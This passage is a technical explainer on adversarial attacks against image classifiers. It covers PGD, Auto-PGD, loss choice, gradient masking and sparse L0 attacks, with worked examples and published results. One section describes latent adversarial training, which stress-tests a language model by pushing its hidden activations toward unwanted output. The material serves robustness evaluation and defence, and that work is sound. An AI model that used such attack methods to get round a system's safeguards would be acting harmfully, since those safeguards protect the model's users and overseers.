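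4. Project the result onto the norm ball and the image box. This is the new $\delta$.
5. Classify $x+\delta$. If the model is wrong, stop. Otherwise return to line 2, until $T$ steps have failed.
6. Return to line 1 with a new random start, until $R$ runs have failed.

Only three lines depend on the norm.

| Line | L-infinity | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | each value uniform between $-\varepsilon$ and $\varepsilon$ | random direction, length at most $\varepsilon$ |
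| 3 | $\delta + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g)$ | $\delta + \alpha\, g/\lVert g\rVert_2$ |
| 4 | clip each value to the budget and the box | rescale to length $\varepsilon$ if longer, and enforce the box |

Mądry and colleagues write out only the L-infinity version. They chose the gradient's sign because it makes the step size $\alpha$ easier to set, since $\alpha$ is then the distance that each value moves. The L2 column follows *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020), which uses the normalised gradient.

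An image counts as robust only if every attack run fails, so extra steps and restarts can lower the measured accuracy but never raise it. Each step requires one forward and one backward pass. Mucsányi and colleagues calculate that adversarial training with $T$ attack steps takes $T+1$ times as much computation per batch as ordinary training, or eight times as much with seven steps.

### An example where one step fails

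Suppose a model has two inputs, both equal to 0.5, and its margin near that point is

$$m(\delta) = 0.55 - 2\delta_1 - 0.5\delta_2 + 4\delta_1\delta_2$$

The attacker has an L-infinity budget of 0.3 and wants a negative margin. At the centre, the gradient of the margin is $(-2, -0.5)$, so the fast gradient sign method raises both values by 0.3. The margin there is 0.16, so the attack fails. It fails because of the last term, which makes the margin increase with the second value once $\delta_1$ exceeds 0.125.

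PGD with a step size of 0.1, started from zero to keep the numbers simple, gives the following sequence.

| Step | Perturbation | Margin | Gradient of the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $(0,\ 0)$ | 0.55 | $(-2,\ -0.5)$ |
| 1 | $(0.1,\ 0.1)$ | 0.34 | $(-1.6,\ -0.1)$ |
| 2 | $(0.2,\ 0.2)$ | 0.21 | $(-1.2,\ 0.3)$ |
| 3 | $(0.3,\ 0.1)$ | 0.02 | $(-1.6,\ 0.7)$ |
| 4 | $(0.3,\ 0)$ | −0.05 | $(-2,\ 0.7)$ |

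After two steps the second gradient entry changes sign, so the second value reverses direction. The fourth step would take the first value to 0.4, but the projection returns it to 0.3, and the model's output is now wrong.

An L2 budget of 0.3 gives a similar result. One full step along the gradient reaches $(0.291, 0.073)$, where the margin is still 0.016, so it fails. Steps of length 0.1 reach $(0.097, 0.024)$ with a margin of 0.353, then $(0.197, 0.030)$ with a margin of 0.165, then $(0.296, 0.015)$ with a margin of −0.031, so the third step succeeds. A fourth step would produce a perturbation of length 0.39, which the projection scales back to length 0.3, at $(0.300, -0.014)$.

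With more steps, the L-infinity attack moves down the edge of the square to the corner $(0.3, -0.3)$ and stays there, because each step now points out of the square in both coordinates and clipping cancels it. The margin at that corner is −0.26. The L2 attack moves around the circle and settles near $(0.289, -0.081)$, where the gradient step points straight outwards and rescaling cancels it. The margin there is −0.08.

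In an image, the L-infinity attack also pushes most perturbation values to the limit. Yang and colleagues found 86.9 percent of the values at the limit after seven sign steps. The L2 ball has no corners, so an L2 attack can keep the perturbation close to zero where gradient entries are small.

### Step size, steps and restarts

The step size and the number of steps together determine how far the attack can move. On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven steps of 2/255 and a budget of 8/255. Seven steps cover 14/255, and the interval for each value is 16/255 wide, so nearly every value can reach either end from a random start. Their MNIST attack used 40 steps of 0.01 with a budget of 0.3, so the steps cover a distance of 0.4 and the interval is 0.6 wide. A third of the random starting values are too far from the limit that the gradient favours to reach it in 40 steps, even if the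 gradient's sign never changes, but all of them can reach it in 100.

The table gives the accuracy of their adversarially trained MNIST network under attacks of increasing cost.

| Attack | Steps per run | Runs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One sign step | 1 | 1 | 95.6% |
| PGD | 40 | 1 | 93.2% |
| PGD | 100 | 1 | 91.8% |
| PGD | 40 | 20 | 90.4% |
| PGD | 100 | 20 | 89.3% |

The last attack takes fifty times as much computation as the first PGD attack and finds errors on another 3.9 percent of the images. On CIFAR-10, accuracy was 56.1 percent under a one-step attack, 50.0 percent under seven steps and 45.8 percent under twenty.

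To see what restarts could add, Mądry and colleagues started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of a few images. The runs ended about as far apart as two random points in the ball, but their final losses were nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack using only gradients would find much higher losses than PGD. This has held up fairly well for their own CIFAR-10 network. Croce and Hein list a reported accuracy of 47.04 percent for that network. Their improved version of PGD, using the same loss, reduced this to 44.75 percent, and adding three other attacks reduced it to 44.04 percent. The conjecture fails badly for some other models.

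Repeated steps make a much larger difference on undefended networks. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, attacked a ResNet-50 with an L-infinity budget of 16/255. One sign step fooled it on 49.2 percent of 1,000 images, and ten steps of 1.6/255 fooled it on 99.6 percent. The ten steps started from the original image and added up to exactly 16/255, so they could not leave the ball, and the improvement came entirely from recomputing the gradient.

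But the ten-step images fooled other networks less often. They fooled VGG-16, another convolutional network, 36.5 percent of the time, compared with 54.6 percent for the one-step images. The extra steps seem to exploit details specific to the attacked network. Adding momentum, which combines each new gradient with a running sum of earlier ones, raised the success rate on VGG-16 to 57.9 percent, and the images still fooled the ResNet-50 99.9 percent of the time. An attacker with white-box access therefore has no reason to give up the extra steps, but they may lower the success rate of an attacker who has to use a substitute network.

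### Cycles

In the worked example, the best second value was at the edge of the interval. Suppose instead that the loss is highest when the second value is 0.04. A sign step of 0.1 from zero overshoots to 0.1. The sign then reverses, and the next step returns to zero. The attack keeps alternating between these two points and never gets closer to 0.04.

A fixed sign step limits each value of the perturbation to certain positions. If the attack starts from zero with $\alpha = \varepsilon/4$, there are nine positions from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$, plus any extra stopping point set by the image box. The number of possible perturbations is finite, so a long enough run must repeat one. For an image with thousands of values, this could in principle take an astronomical number of steps. In *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, Doldo, Everett and colleagues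 (2025) found that it often takes fewer than a hundred. The cycles they observed lay on the surface of the ball. They attribute them to the attack repeatedly stepping toward a maximum outside the ball and being projected back.

Their method adds two checks to each step. If the model misclassifies the image, the attack stops and reports success. If the current perturbation has occurred before in the run, the attack stops and reports failure. To save memory, the attack stores only a hash of each perturbation, a short code computed from its values.

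The second check doesn't change the result, because with a fixed step size and no momentum or randomness, the next perturbation depends only on the current one. Once a perturbation repeats, the attack goes through the same sequence again, and every image in that sequence has already failed to fool the model. This guarantee covers only the current run, and an attack with a different start, step size or loss might still find an adversarial example. It also assumes that the gradient computation is exactly repeatable and that no two different perturbations share a hash. In practice, accuracy with and without the check was identical on all twelve models tested.

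With a limit of 1,000 steps per image and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$, the savings were as follows.

| Dataset | Models | Reduction in PGD steps |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 5 | 42% for one model, 90–92% for four |
| CIFAR-10 | 3 | 46%, 95% and 96% |
| CIFAR-100 | 4 | under 2% for two models, 96% for two |

These savings come from the cycle check alone, since the ordinary PGD runs in the comparison also stopped after a success. On the two models that rarely cycled, computing the hashes made the attack up to 2 percent slower. Stopping after a success also saves computation, because successful attacks needed a median of only two or three steps on every model. Doldo and colleagues report that three popular software libraries still run all the requested steps.

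A run of 1,000 steps that starts to cycle after 80 is no stronger than a run of 80, so the number of steps in a published evaluation is weak evidence of how thorough it was. Doldo and colleagues also used the steps saved by stopping at a cycle for new random starts. On seven CIFAR models, this lowered measured accuracy by at most 0.34 percentage points, so the new starts produced few additional adversarial examples with the same loss and step size.

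### Auto-PGD

Shorter steps would get closer to the maximum at 0.04, but an attack that used them from the start would explore little of the ball. Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD (APGD) to start with very long steps and shorten them when progress stalls. The user chooses only the number of iterations.

The first step size is $2\varepsilon$. Under L-infinity, this is the full width of the interval, so every value with a nonzero gradient entry goes straight to one of its limits. Let $s(g)$ be the steepest step of size 1, $\eta$ the current step size and $P$ the projection. Each iteration first computes an ordinary PGD update and then mixes it with the previous move:

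$$z = P\big(\delta_k + \eta\, s(g_k)\big)$$

$$\delta_{k+1} = P\big(\delta_k + 0.75\,(z - \delta_k) + 0.25\,(\delta_k - \delta_{k-1})\big)$$

The second term in the mixture is the momentum, which keeps part of the previous direction. This matters most in the early iterations, when a single gradient step can move the perturbation across the whole ball.

At fixed checkpoints, APGD decides whether to halve the step size. In a run of 100 iterations, the checkpoints come after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step if either of these conditions holds:

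- Fewer than 75 percent of the iterations since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size was the same at the last checkpoint, and the best loss found so far hasn't improved since then.

The second condition detects when the loss goes up and down without exceeding its previous maximum. After halving the step, APGD restarts from the perturbation with the highest loss so far, because a short step can explore only the area around its starting point. If APGD halves the step at every checkpoint, the step has fallen to $\varepsilon/64$ after iteration 93. The checkpoints depend on the length of the run, so a longer run explores for longer. Its loss rises more slowly at first but ends higher.

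Croce and Hein compared APGD with six versions of fixed-step PGD, which used step sizes of $\varepsilon/10$, $\varepsilon/4$ and $2\varepsilon$, each with and without momentum. They ran each attack five times, with 100 iterations per run. On 43 models trained for L-infinity robustness, APGD beat the best of the six versions on 32 models with the cross-entropy loss and on 37 with the margin loss. This is a demanding comparison, because a user would have to run all six versions to know which is best. Among the six, the version with momentum and a step size of $\varepsilon/4$ was most often the best.

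| Loss | Average accuracy, PGD with momentum, $\varepsilon/4$ | Average accuracy, APGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| Difference of logits ratio | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Changing the step rule gains between 0.8 and 1.9 percentage points on average, while replacing the cross-entropy loss gains more than 4 points, whichever step rule the attacker uses.

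Doldo and colleagues dispute the advantage of APGD and report that fixed-step PGD often does better. One of their APGD results is hard to reconcile with Croce and Hein's earlier evaluation. For a CIFAR-10 model by Carmon and colleagues, they report 69.35 percent accuracy under APGD and 62.02 percent under PGD, but Croce and Hein obtained 61.74 percent with APGD on the same model, with the same budget and loss. Doldo and colleagues allowed up to 500 iterations per image, so a shortage of iterations doesn't explain the weaker result. On three of the other six models they tested, APGD and PGD were within about 1.3 points of each other. Their claim that PGD is often the stronger attack depends on this comparison, though their cycle detection doesn't.

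### When the loss gives no direction

Both PGD and APGD need a gradient that points somewhere useful. The cross-entropy loss can fail to provide one because, as in the two-class case, its gradient shrinks as the model becomes more confident. For any number of classes, it is

$$\nabla_x L = -(1-p_y)\nabla_x f_y + \sum_{i \neq y} p_i \nabla_x f_i$$

Taking the sign or applying L2 normalisation turns a tiny gradient into a full-size step, but neither can recover a gradient that the computer has rounded to zero. In single precision, the usual format for neural networks, a probability within about $3 \times 10^{-8}$ of 1 is rounded to exactly 1. With two classes, this happens at a margin of about 17, and the first term then becomes zero. The other terms become too small to store at margins of around 100, or earlier if backpropagation shrinks them further.

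A model can reach such margins without being any more robust. Multiplying all its scores by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, so the same adversarial examples exist. In the earlier example, this changes the scores from (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) to (200, 100, 10), and the cross-entropy loss falls from 0.42 to a value so small that the computer rounds it to zero.

Croce and Hein demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues. Nearly every entry of the model's loss gradient was zero, and 100 steps of PGD achieved almost nothing. Dividing the scores by a constant before computing the loss made the attack work with the same budget, step and projection.

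The margin avoids the problem in most cases because its gradient contains no probabilities. Its size still depends on the scale of the scores, so an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio (DLR), which divides the margin by another difference between scores:

$$\text{DLR}(x,y) = -\frac{f_y - \max_{i \neq y} f_i}{f_{(1)} - f_{(3)}}$$

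Here $f_{(1)}$ and $f_{(3)}$ are the highest and third-highest scores. Multiplying all the scores by a constant scales the numerator and denominator by the same factor, and adding a constant changes neither. The DLR is therefore $-1.0/1.9 = -0.53$ for both (2.0, 1.0, 0.1) and (200, 100, 10). It is positive only when the model is wrong.

Because of the denominator, an attack that maximises the DLR also favours images where one wrong class scores close to the correct class and the third class scores lower. This often leads to an error, but it can also steer the attack away from an image that is nearly misclassified. For the scores (1.0, 0.9, 0.9), for example, the margin is only 0.1, but the DLR is $-1$, the lowest value it can have for a correctly classified image.

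A targeted version replaces the highest-scoring wrong class with a chosen class $t$ and adjusts the denominator. Croce and Hein run it against the nine wrong classes with the highest initial scores. The table compares the three losses under APGD on four CIFAR-10 models, each named after the first author of the paper that introduced it.

| Model | Unperturbed | Cross-entropy | DLR | Targeted DLR |
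|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.14% | 44.75% | 46.03% | 44.28% |
| Carmon | 89.69% | 61.74% | 60.64% | 59.54% |
| Atzmon | 81.30% | 79.67% | 44.50% | 41.16% |
| Pang, without adversarial training | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.49% | 0.00% |

The choice of loss changes measured robustness by about two points for the first two models, but for the last it makes the difference between appearing highly robust and appearing not robust at all. An evaluator can't know in advance which kind of model they have, so it makes sense to run attacks with at least two losses. This is one reason AutoAttack includes APGD with both cross-entropy and targeted DLR.

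Across the 43 models, the plain margin loss was up to 21 points worse than the DLR loss and at most 5 points better. On six models trained for L2 robustness, the choice of loss hardly mattered. Cross-entropy did best against defences that add randomness to the model. It keeps reducing the probability of the correct class after the first error, so the model is more likely to still misclassify the input when its output varies.

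### Gradient masking

Rounding is an accidental form of gradient masking that a better loss can fix, but some models have gradients that are unreliable for the attack whatever loss it uses. Croce and Hein tested a defence by Xiao and colleagues that makes the classifier discontinuous, so that its output can jump when the input barely changes. The gradient describes the slope between these jumps and contains no information about the jumps.

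The defence had a reported accuracy of 52.4 percent at a budget of 0.031. APGD reduced this to 39.99 percent with cross-entropy and 32.34 percent with targeted DLR. Square Attack, which tries random changes to square regions and never computes a gradient, reduced it to 20.44 percent. With more queries and ten restarts, Square Attack reduced accuracy to 8.0 percent on a sample of 500 images. All these adversarial examples were within the budget, so PGD's projection would have left them unchanged.

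Fixed-step PGD beat APGD by more than a percentage point mainly on models with gradient masking, where it did best with the longest step, $2\varepsilon$. On most other models, that step size was much worse than shorter ones. Croce and Hein suggest that such long steps amount to a random search partly guided by the gradient. When a very long step beats shorter ones, or an attack without gradients beats PGD, the evaluator should suspect masking and distrust the accuracy measured with PGD.

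### Hidden activations and physical fields

The algorithm can perturb any continuous quantity, not just pixels, if the attacker can compute a gradient with respect to it and project onto a norm ball. The size of the perturbation must also be meaningful, or the result provides little evidence about robustness.

Latent adversarial training applies repeated steps and projections to a language model's hidden activations, the vectors of numbers that its layers pass to one another. An attacker can shift these vectors slightly in the direction of a gradient, which isn't possible with text because it consists of separate tokens. With an L2 budget, the attacker adds a perturbation to the activations at a chosen layer, takes normalised gradient steps towards unwanted output, and scales the perturbation back to length $\varepsilon$ whenever it grows longer than that. The developer then trains the model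 to behave well despite the perturbation.

The budget here limits how far the attacker may push the model's internal state. There is no pixel range to enforce, and activations differ in scale between layers, so the same $\varepsilon$ may be large at one layer and negligible at another. A perturbation within the budget may also produce a state that no text would cause. A successful attack at a given $\varepsilon$ therefore doesn't show that a harmful prompt exists, and a failed attack doesn't rule one out unless the $\varepsilon$-ball contains the states that harmful prompts produce.

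In physics, the perturbed quantity can have a direct physical meaning. Sun (2025, revised 2026), in *Solver-Integrated Adversarial Attacking and Training of Neural Operators*, attacks neural operators, which are networks trained to imitate slow numerical solvers for differential equations. The input might be the velocity of a fluid at every point at the start, and the output its velocity at a later time. The budget limits a norm of the change to this whole input field. For the L2 norm of a function on an interval, this means

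$$\|\delta\| = \sqrt{\int \delta(s)^2\, ds} \leq \varepsilon$$

Unlike the L2 norm of an image, this integral doesn't grow when we store the same field on a finer grid. For Darcy flow, which describes fluid moving through a porous material, the input is a map with two possible values at each point. The attacker can make at most $K$ flips from one value to the other, so the budget is a count, like L0.

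The larger difference from image classification is that the right answer changes with the input. A small change to a photograph of a cat should leave it a cat, but a change to the initial velocity should change the later velocity. If $F$ is the network and $G$ is the solver, Sun therefore maximises

$$\|F(x+\delta) - G(x+\delta)\|$$

and differentiates through both. The alternatives are to maximise the change in the network's own output, $\|F(x+\delta) - F(x)\|$, or its distance from the old solution, $\|F(x+\delta) - G(x)\|$. The first alternative has a zero gradient at $\delta = 0$, where it is at its minimum, so the attack can't even begin without a nonzero start.

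The table gives the network's average error against the solver after 100 steps on 50 inputs to Burgers' equation, a simple model of fluid motion.

| L2 budget | Maximise change in output | Maximise distance from old solution | Maximise true error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 0.103 | 0.102 | 0.131 |
| 0.5 | 0.098 | 0.096 | 0.279 |
| 1.0 | 0.099 | 0.091 | 0.726 |

The attack in the last column has an advantage because it maximises the quantity that the table measures. But the values in the other two columns don't rise when the budget grows eightfold. Those attacks find inputs whose correct solution changes a lot, and the network follows the change. An evaluator who held the old solution fixed would count this correct behaviour as an error.

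For Burgers' equation, training on the inputs found by the third attack reduced the rise in loss under attack from 0.0092 to 0.0031, while training on inputs from either of the other two attacks reduced it to about 0.006. For Darcy flow, however, training on the third attack's inputs made the network less accurate on its original data. For the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, running the solver backwards to obtain gradients took so much memory and time that Sun could complete only six rounds of training.

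## Why are L0 budgets harder for gradient methods?

Under L2 and L-infinity budgets, an attacker can take short steps and recompute the gradient after each one, so the linear approximation only has to hold near the current image. Under an L0 budget of $k$ pixels, the attacker has to choose which pixels to change and which colours to give them. These choices depend on each other, because changing a pixel to one colour may lower the margin while changing it to another may raise it.

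A CIFAR-10 image has 1,024 pixels, so there are about $5 \times 10^{41}$ ways to pick 20 of them. Even if each chosen pixel can take only the eight colours whose channels are all 0 or 1, each set of 20 allows about $10^{18}$ colourings. *A Modified Exact Penalty Approach for General Constrained ℓ0-Sparse Optimization Problems* (Kanzow and Weiß, 2025) notes that even minimising a quadratic function plus an L0 penalty is NP-hard. No known algorithm solves every such problem in time polynomial in the number of variables.

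Practical methods therefore approximate the L0 constraint. The simplest approach replaces the L0 count with the L1 norm, which is convex but doesn't force a perturbation to be sparse. For example, an attacker can spread the CIFAR-10 L1 budget of 12 over all 3,072 values of an image. *Sparse-PGD* (Zhong and Liu, 2024) cites evidence that the L1 version of AutoAttack finds non-sparse perturbations.

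### Why a full pixel change is hard to predict

A recent preprint, *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026), gives a bound on the error of the linear approximation when one pixel changes. Let $v$ be the change to pixel $i$ and $g_i$ the part of the margin's gradient that belongs to its three channels. The linear approximation gives a change in the margin of $g_i \cdot v$. Suppose that, as the pixel moves, its gradient changes by at most $\lambda_i$ per unit of distance. After a fraction $t$ of the move, the gradient is then off by at most $\lambda_i t\|v\|_2$. Adding up this error along the move gives

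$$|\Delta m - g_i \cdot v| \ \leq\ \int_0^1 \lambda_i\, t\, \|v\|_2^2\, dt \ =\ \frac{\lambda_i \|v\|_2^2}{2} \ \leq\ \frac{3\lambda_i}{2}$$

where $\Delta m$ is the true change in the margin. The last step holds because each of the three channels can change by at most 1.

The error bound grows with the square of the step's length, so it is tiny for a short step. Turning a pixel from black to white is a step about 32 times as long as moving it by 8/255 in every channel. The predicted change is therefore about 32 times as large, but the error bound is about 1,000 times as large.

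A small example shows how following the gradient can lead an attacker to choose the wrong pixel. Suppose a greyscale image has two black pixels and the attacker may change one of them. Raising the first by $v$ changes the margin by $-2v + 2.5v^2$, and raising the second by $v$ changes it by $-0.6v$. The gradient is steeper at the first pixel, which is the better choice for a change of 0.03. But turning the first pixel white raises the margin by 0.5, while turning the second white lowers it by 0.6. The most the first pixel can lower the margin is 0.4, at $v = 0.4$.

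If the predicted fall in the margin exceeds the error bound, the change is certain to reduce the margin. But the preprint doesn't estimate $\lambda_i$, and common networks are only piecewise smooth. The bound explains why a gradient can fail under an L0 budget, but finding out how often it fails requires measurements.

### Early attacks and PGD0

The first sparse attacks were greedy. The saliency attack in *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* uses the gradients of the class scores to pick the most promising pixels, changes them, and repeats until the model makes an error. Carlini and Wagner removed changes instead of adding them. They ran their L2 attack, used the product of the gradient and the perturbation to find the changes that contributed least, reset those to their original values, and repeated until the L2 attack no longer succeeded.

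Croce and Hein compared both attacks with CornerSearch, their own gradient-free attack. CornerSearch changes one pixel at a time to each of the eight extreme colours and ranks the 8,192 resulting images by how far they push the model towards an error. It then tries random combinations of these changes, drawn mostly from the top of the list. On a CIFAR-10 network, the saliency attack changed a median of 47 pixels, Carlini and Wagner's attack 11, and CornerSearch 2. Relying on the gradient-based attacks would therefore greatly overestimate how many pixels must change to fool this network.

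In the same paper, Croce and Hein adapted PGD to L0. Their attack, PGD0, takes a gradient step and keeps the best $k$ pixels:

$$\delta \leftarrow P_k\Big(\delta + \eta\,\frac{g}{\|g\|_1}\Big)$$

Here $g$ is the gradient of the loss, $\eta$ is the step size, and $P_k$ is the exact projection onto the L0 budget and the image box. With a budget of 10 pixels, an ordinary CIFAR-10 model kept 7.0 percent accuracy against PGD0 and 2.2 percent against CornerSearch. PGD0 was much faster, but it needs a separate run for each value of $k$.

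Zhong and Liu report that PGD0 easily gets stuck in local maxima. The projection makes this likely because it erases all changes to the pixels it doesn't keep. Suppose $k=1$ and the attack has already changed one greyscale pixel by 0.9. If the next step changes a second pixel by 0.6, the projection keeps the first change and undoes the second. Even if the second pixel has the larger gradient at every step, its changes never accumulate, so it can replace the first only if its change in a single step exceeds the first pixel's total change.

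### Sparse-PGD

Zhong and Liu's attack, Sparse-PGD, keeps a record for the rejected pixels. It writes the perturbation as $\delta = p \odot m$, where $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry. The array $p$ stores a proposed change for every pixel, and the mask $m$ is 1 for the $k$ pixels in use and 0 for the rest. Each pixel also has a continuous score $u_i$, which determines whether it enters the mask. One iteration consists of three updates:

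$$p \leftarrow \text{clip}\big(p + \alpha\,\text{sign}(g_p)\big)$$

$$u \leftarrow u + \beta\,\frac{g_u}{\|g_u\|_2}$$

$$m \leftarrow \text{1 for the } k \text{ largest entries of } \text{sigmoid}(u),\ \text{0 elsewhere}$$

Clipping keeps $x+p$ inside the image box, and the sigmoid function maps each score to a value between 0 and 1. The box is the only constraint on the colours, so the attack can update them with the sign step from L-infinity attacks.

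The selection of the $k$ largest scores has no useful derivative, because a small change in the scores usually leaves the mask as it was. Sparse-PGD ignores the selection when it computes the gradient of the scores. With $g$ as the gradient of the loss with respect to $\delta$, it uses

$$g_{u,i} = \text{sigmoid}'(u_i) \sum_{c=1}^{3} g_{ic}\, p_{ic}$$

The sum is the linear prediction of how much the loss would rise if pixel $i$ took its stored change in full. A pixel outside the mask can therefore build up its score over many iterations, which PGD0 doesn't allow. But the score may be unreliable because it depends on a linear prediction for a full pixel change.

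Zhong and Liu update the colours with two versions of the gradient. The projected version, $g_p = g \odot m$, updates only the pixels in the mask and matches the image the model receives. The unprojected version, $g_p = g \odot \text{sigmoid}(u)$, updates the stored colours of all pixels, so a pixel may already have a useful colour when it enters the mask. Neither version is always stronger, so they run both. If the mask stays the same for three consecutive iterations without success, the attack draws new random scores.

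### σ-zero

Cinà, Villani and colleagues (2024), in *σ-zero*, introduced a minimum-norm attack for L0. It counts colour values, not pixels, and replaces the count with a smooth function:

$$\hat{\ell}_0(\delta) = \sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{\delta_i^2}{\delta_i^2 + \sigma}, \qquad \sigma = 0.001$$

A change of 0.5 adds 0.996 to this sum, and a change of 0.02 adds 0.29. The slope is over a thousand times as steep at 0.02 as at 0.5, so gradient descent on the sum mostly removes small changes and leaves large ones nearly unchanged.

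The attack minimises the sum of $\hat{\ell}_0(\delta)/d$ and a loss that equals the margin plus 1 while the model is right and zero once it is wrong. The loss has no gradient after an error, so the attack then works only on sparsity. If shrinking the perturbation restores the correct answer, the loss becomes active again. Let $h$ be the gradient of the combined objective and $\eta$ the step size, which falls from 1 during the run. Each iteration does the following:

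1. Subtract $\eta\, h/\|h\|_\infty$ from $\delta$, and clip the result to the image box.
2. Set every entry of $\delta$ with magnitude below a threshold $\tau$ to exactly zero.
3. Raise $\tau$ by $0.01\eta$ if the model is now wrong, and lower it by the same amount if it is right.

The second operation is necessary because the smooth function pushes entries close to zero but not exactly to zero, and any nonzero entry still counts as a changed value. The threshold starts at 0.3, so if no value reaches the edge of the box, the first iteration keeps the values whose gradient entries are at least 30 percent of the largest. The threshold then adapts to each image, so nobody has to tune a weight to balance misclassification against sparsity.

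Cinà and colleagues report that σ-zero beat every competing sparse attack in their tests on success rate, perturbation size and speed. In the preprint's tests at fixed pixel budgets, it was much weaker than the best alternatives on CIFAR-10. With a budget of 20 pixels, nine robust models kept 19 to 37 percent accuracy under σ-zero and 5 to 14 percent under a combination of other attacks. This comparison is somewhat unfair to σ-zero, because it counts changed values rather than pixels and so isn't designed to concentrate its changes in a few pixels. On two of the five ImageNet models, at 50 pixels, its results were statistically indistinguishable from those of the preprint's own attack.

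### Sparse-RS and sparse-AutoAttack

Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *Sparse-RS*, replace the gradient with random search. The attack starts from $k$ random pixels with random colours. At each step it removes $q$ of these pixels and adds $q$ others, choosing both groups uniformly at random, and gives each new pixel a random extreme colour. It then runs the model once. If $S$ is the current set of pixels with their colours, $S'$ the proposed one and $\ell$ the attacker's objective, such as the margin, the update is

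$$S \leftarrow \begin{cases} S' & \text{if } \ell(S') < \ell(S) \\ S & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The attack swaps fewer pixels at a time as it runs, starting with large rearrangements and ending with one or two pixels. It needs only the model's scores, yet Croce and colleagues reported that it beat all the white-box L0 attacks available at the time, on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

Zhong and Liu combine both versions of Sparse-PGD with Sparse-RS in an ensemble called sparse-AutoAttack. An image counts as robust only if all three attacks fail on it.

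The ensemble's compute is easiest to measure in forward passes, counting each backward pass as two. One iteration of Sparse-PGD then takes the equivalent of three forward passes and one of Sparse-RS takes one, so sparse-AutoAttack takes up to seven for every iteration it gives each attack. It takes fewer when an early attack succeeds on an image, because the later attacks don't have to run.

### Models on which gradients mislead

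Sparse-RS is in the ensemble because gradient-based attacks can fail badly on models trained to resist them. One such model, sAT, was adversarially trained against Sparse-PGD. Another, sTRADES, was trained with an added penalty for giving different predictions on a clean image and its perturbed version. Training used a budget of 120 pixels for both models. The preprint's attacks on them used a budget of 20 pixels and 10,000 iterations each.

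| Attack | Accuracy of sAT | Accuracy of sTRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse-PGD, projected | 75.4% | 84.0% |
| Sparse-PGD, unprojected | 75.0% | 80.5% |
| PGD0 | 75.7% | 85.1% |
| σ-zero | 78.4% | 85.8% |
| Sparse-RS | 35.2% | 61.4% |

An evaluator who used only gradient-based attacks would measure 75 percent robust accuracy for sAT, but random search finds adversarial examples for more than half of the images counted as robust. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) had obtained nearly the same figures for sAT in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, with about 75 percent under Sparse-PGD and 36.2 percent under Sparse-RS.

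This is gradient masking. On these models, the pixels that the gradient ranks as most useful tend to be less useful than the others. Training against Sparse-PGD seems to have made the gradient point to the wrong pixels while leaving many adversarial examples in place.

### What the gradient predicts

To find out which uses of the gradient are safe, the preprint compares linear predictions with the true changes in the margin at two points in a search, just before steps 100 and 1,000. At each point, it tests every possible addition or removal of a single pixel. The table gives the results before step 1,000. The first three columns are correlations, where 1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none, and a negative value means the gradient points the wrong way on average. The last column is the share of added pixels for which the gradient's sign gives the best of the eight extreme colours. Random guessing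 would achieve 12.5 percent.

| Models | Size of the effect of adding a pixel | Ranking of pixels to add | Ranking of pixels to remove | Sign gives the best colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, nine robust models | 0.10 to 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.28 | 0.07 to 0.44 | 26–36% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary model | −0.09 | 0.00 | 0.14 | 23% |
| CIFAR-10, sAT and sTRADES | −0.29, −0.13 | −0.24, −0.17 | −0.15, −0.14 | 13%, 11% |
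| ImageNet, four robust models | −0.05 to 0.04 | 0.06 to 0.12 | 0.63 to 0.65 | 15–23% |
| ImageNet, ordinary model | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.43 | 21% |

On every model, the gradient was a poor guide to how much adding or removing a pixel would change the margin. On ImageNet, it was much better at identifying which pixels to remove than which to add. It can be most misleading for the pixels where it is largest. On two robust ImageNet models, the linear approximation predicted that adding one of the top 0.1 percent of candidate pixels would lower the margin by 0.07 to 0.08 on average, but doing so raised it by 0.02 to 0.05 on average.

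### Gradient-guided random search

The preprint derives five rules from these measurements:

- Keep a change only if the model's true margin falls, whatever the gradient predicts.
- Follow the gradient loosely when choosing pixels to add.
- Follow it more closely when choosing pixels to remove.
- Set a new pixel's colour from the sign of the gradient, and spend no further steps on adjusting colours.
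- Don't propose the same pixel again until the search has accepted a change.

A simplified case shows the reason for the first rule. Suppose 50 of the 1,024 pixels are helpful, the attacker may change 20, and the attack succeeds once 10 of those are helpful. The gradient contains no information about which pixels are helpful. An attack that moves to a new set at every step, whether or not the set is better, succeeds at most about once in 70 million steps. A random search that swaps one pixel at a time and keeps only improvements needs about 300 steps, because it keeps every helpful pixel it finds. This calculation assumes that every helpful pixel lowers the margin by the same amount, but the effects in a real network are much less uniform.

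The attack that follows these rules is gradient-guided random search (GRS). It uses two scores, where $x_{ic}$ is the original value of channel $c$ in pixel $i$, $g$ is the gradient at the current image and $v_j$ is the current change to pixel $j$:

$$\Phi_i = \sum_{c=1}^{3} \max\big(-g_{ic}(1-x_{ic}),\ g_{ic}x_{ic}\big) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \kappa_j = -g_j \cdot v_j$$

The score $\Phi_i$ is the predicted fall in the margin from adding pixel $i$ at its best extreme colour. It is the same total that determines the steepest L0 step, except that GRS recomputes it during the search. The score $\kappa_j$ is the predicted contribution of a pixel that the attack has already changed. The algorithm then works as follows:

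1. Start with $k$ random pixels at random colours, and compute the margin and the gradient.
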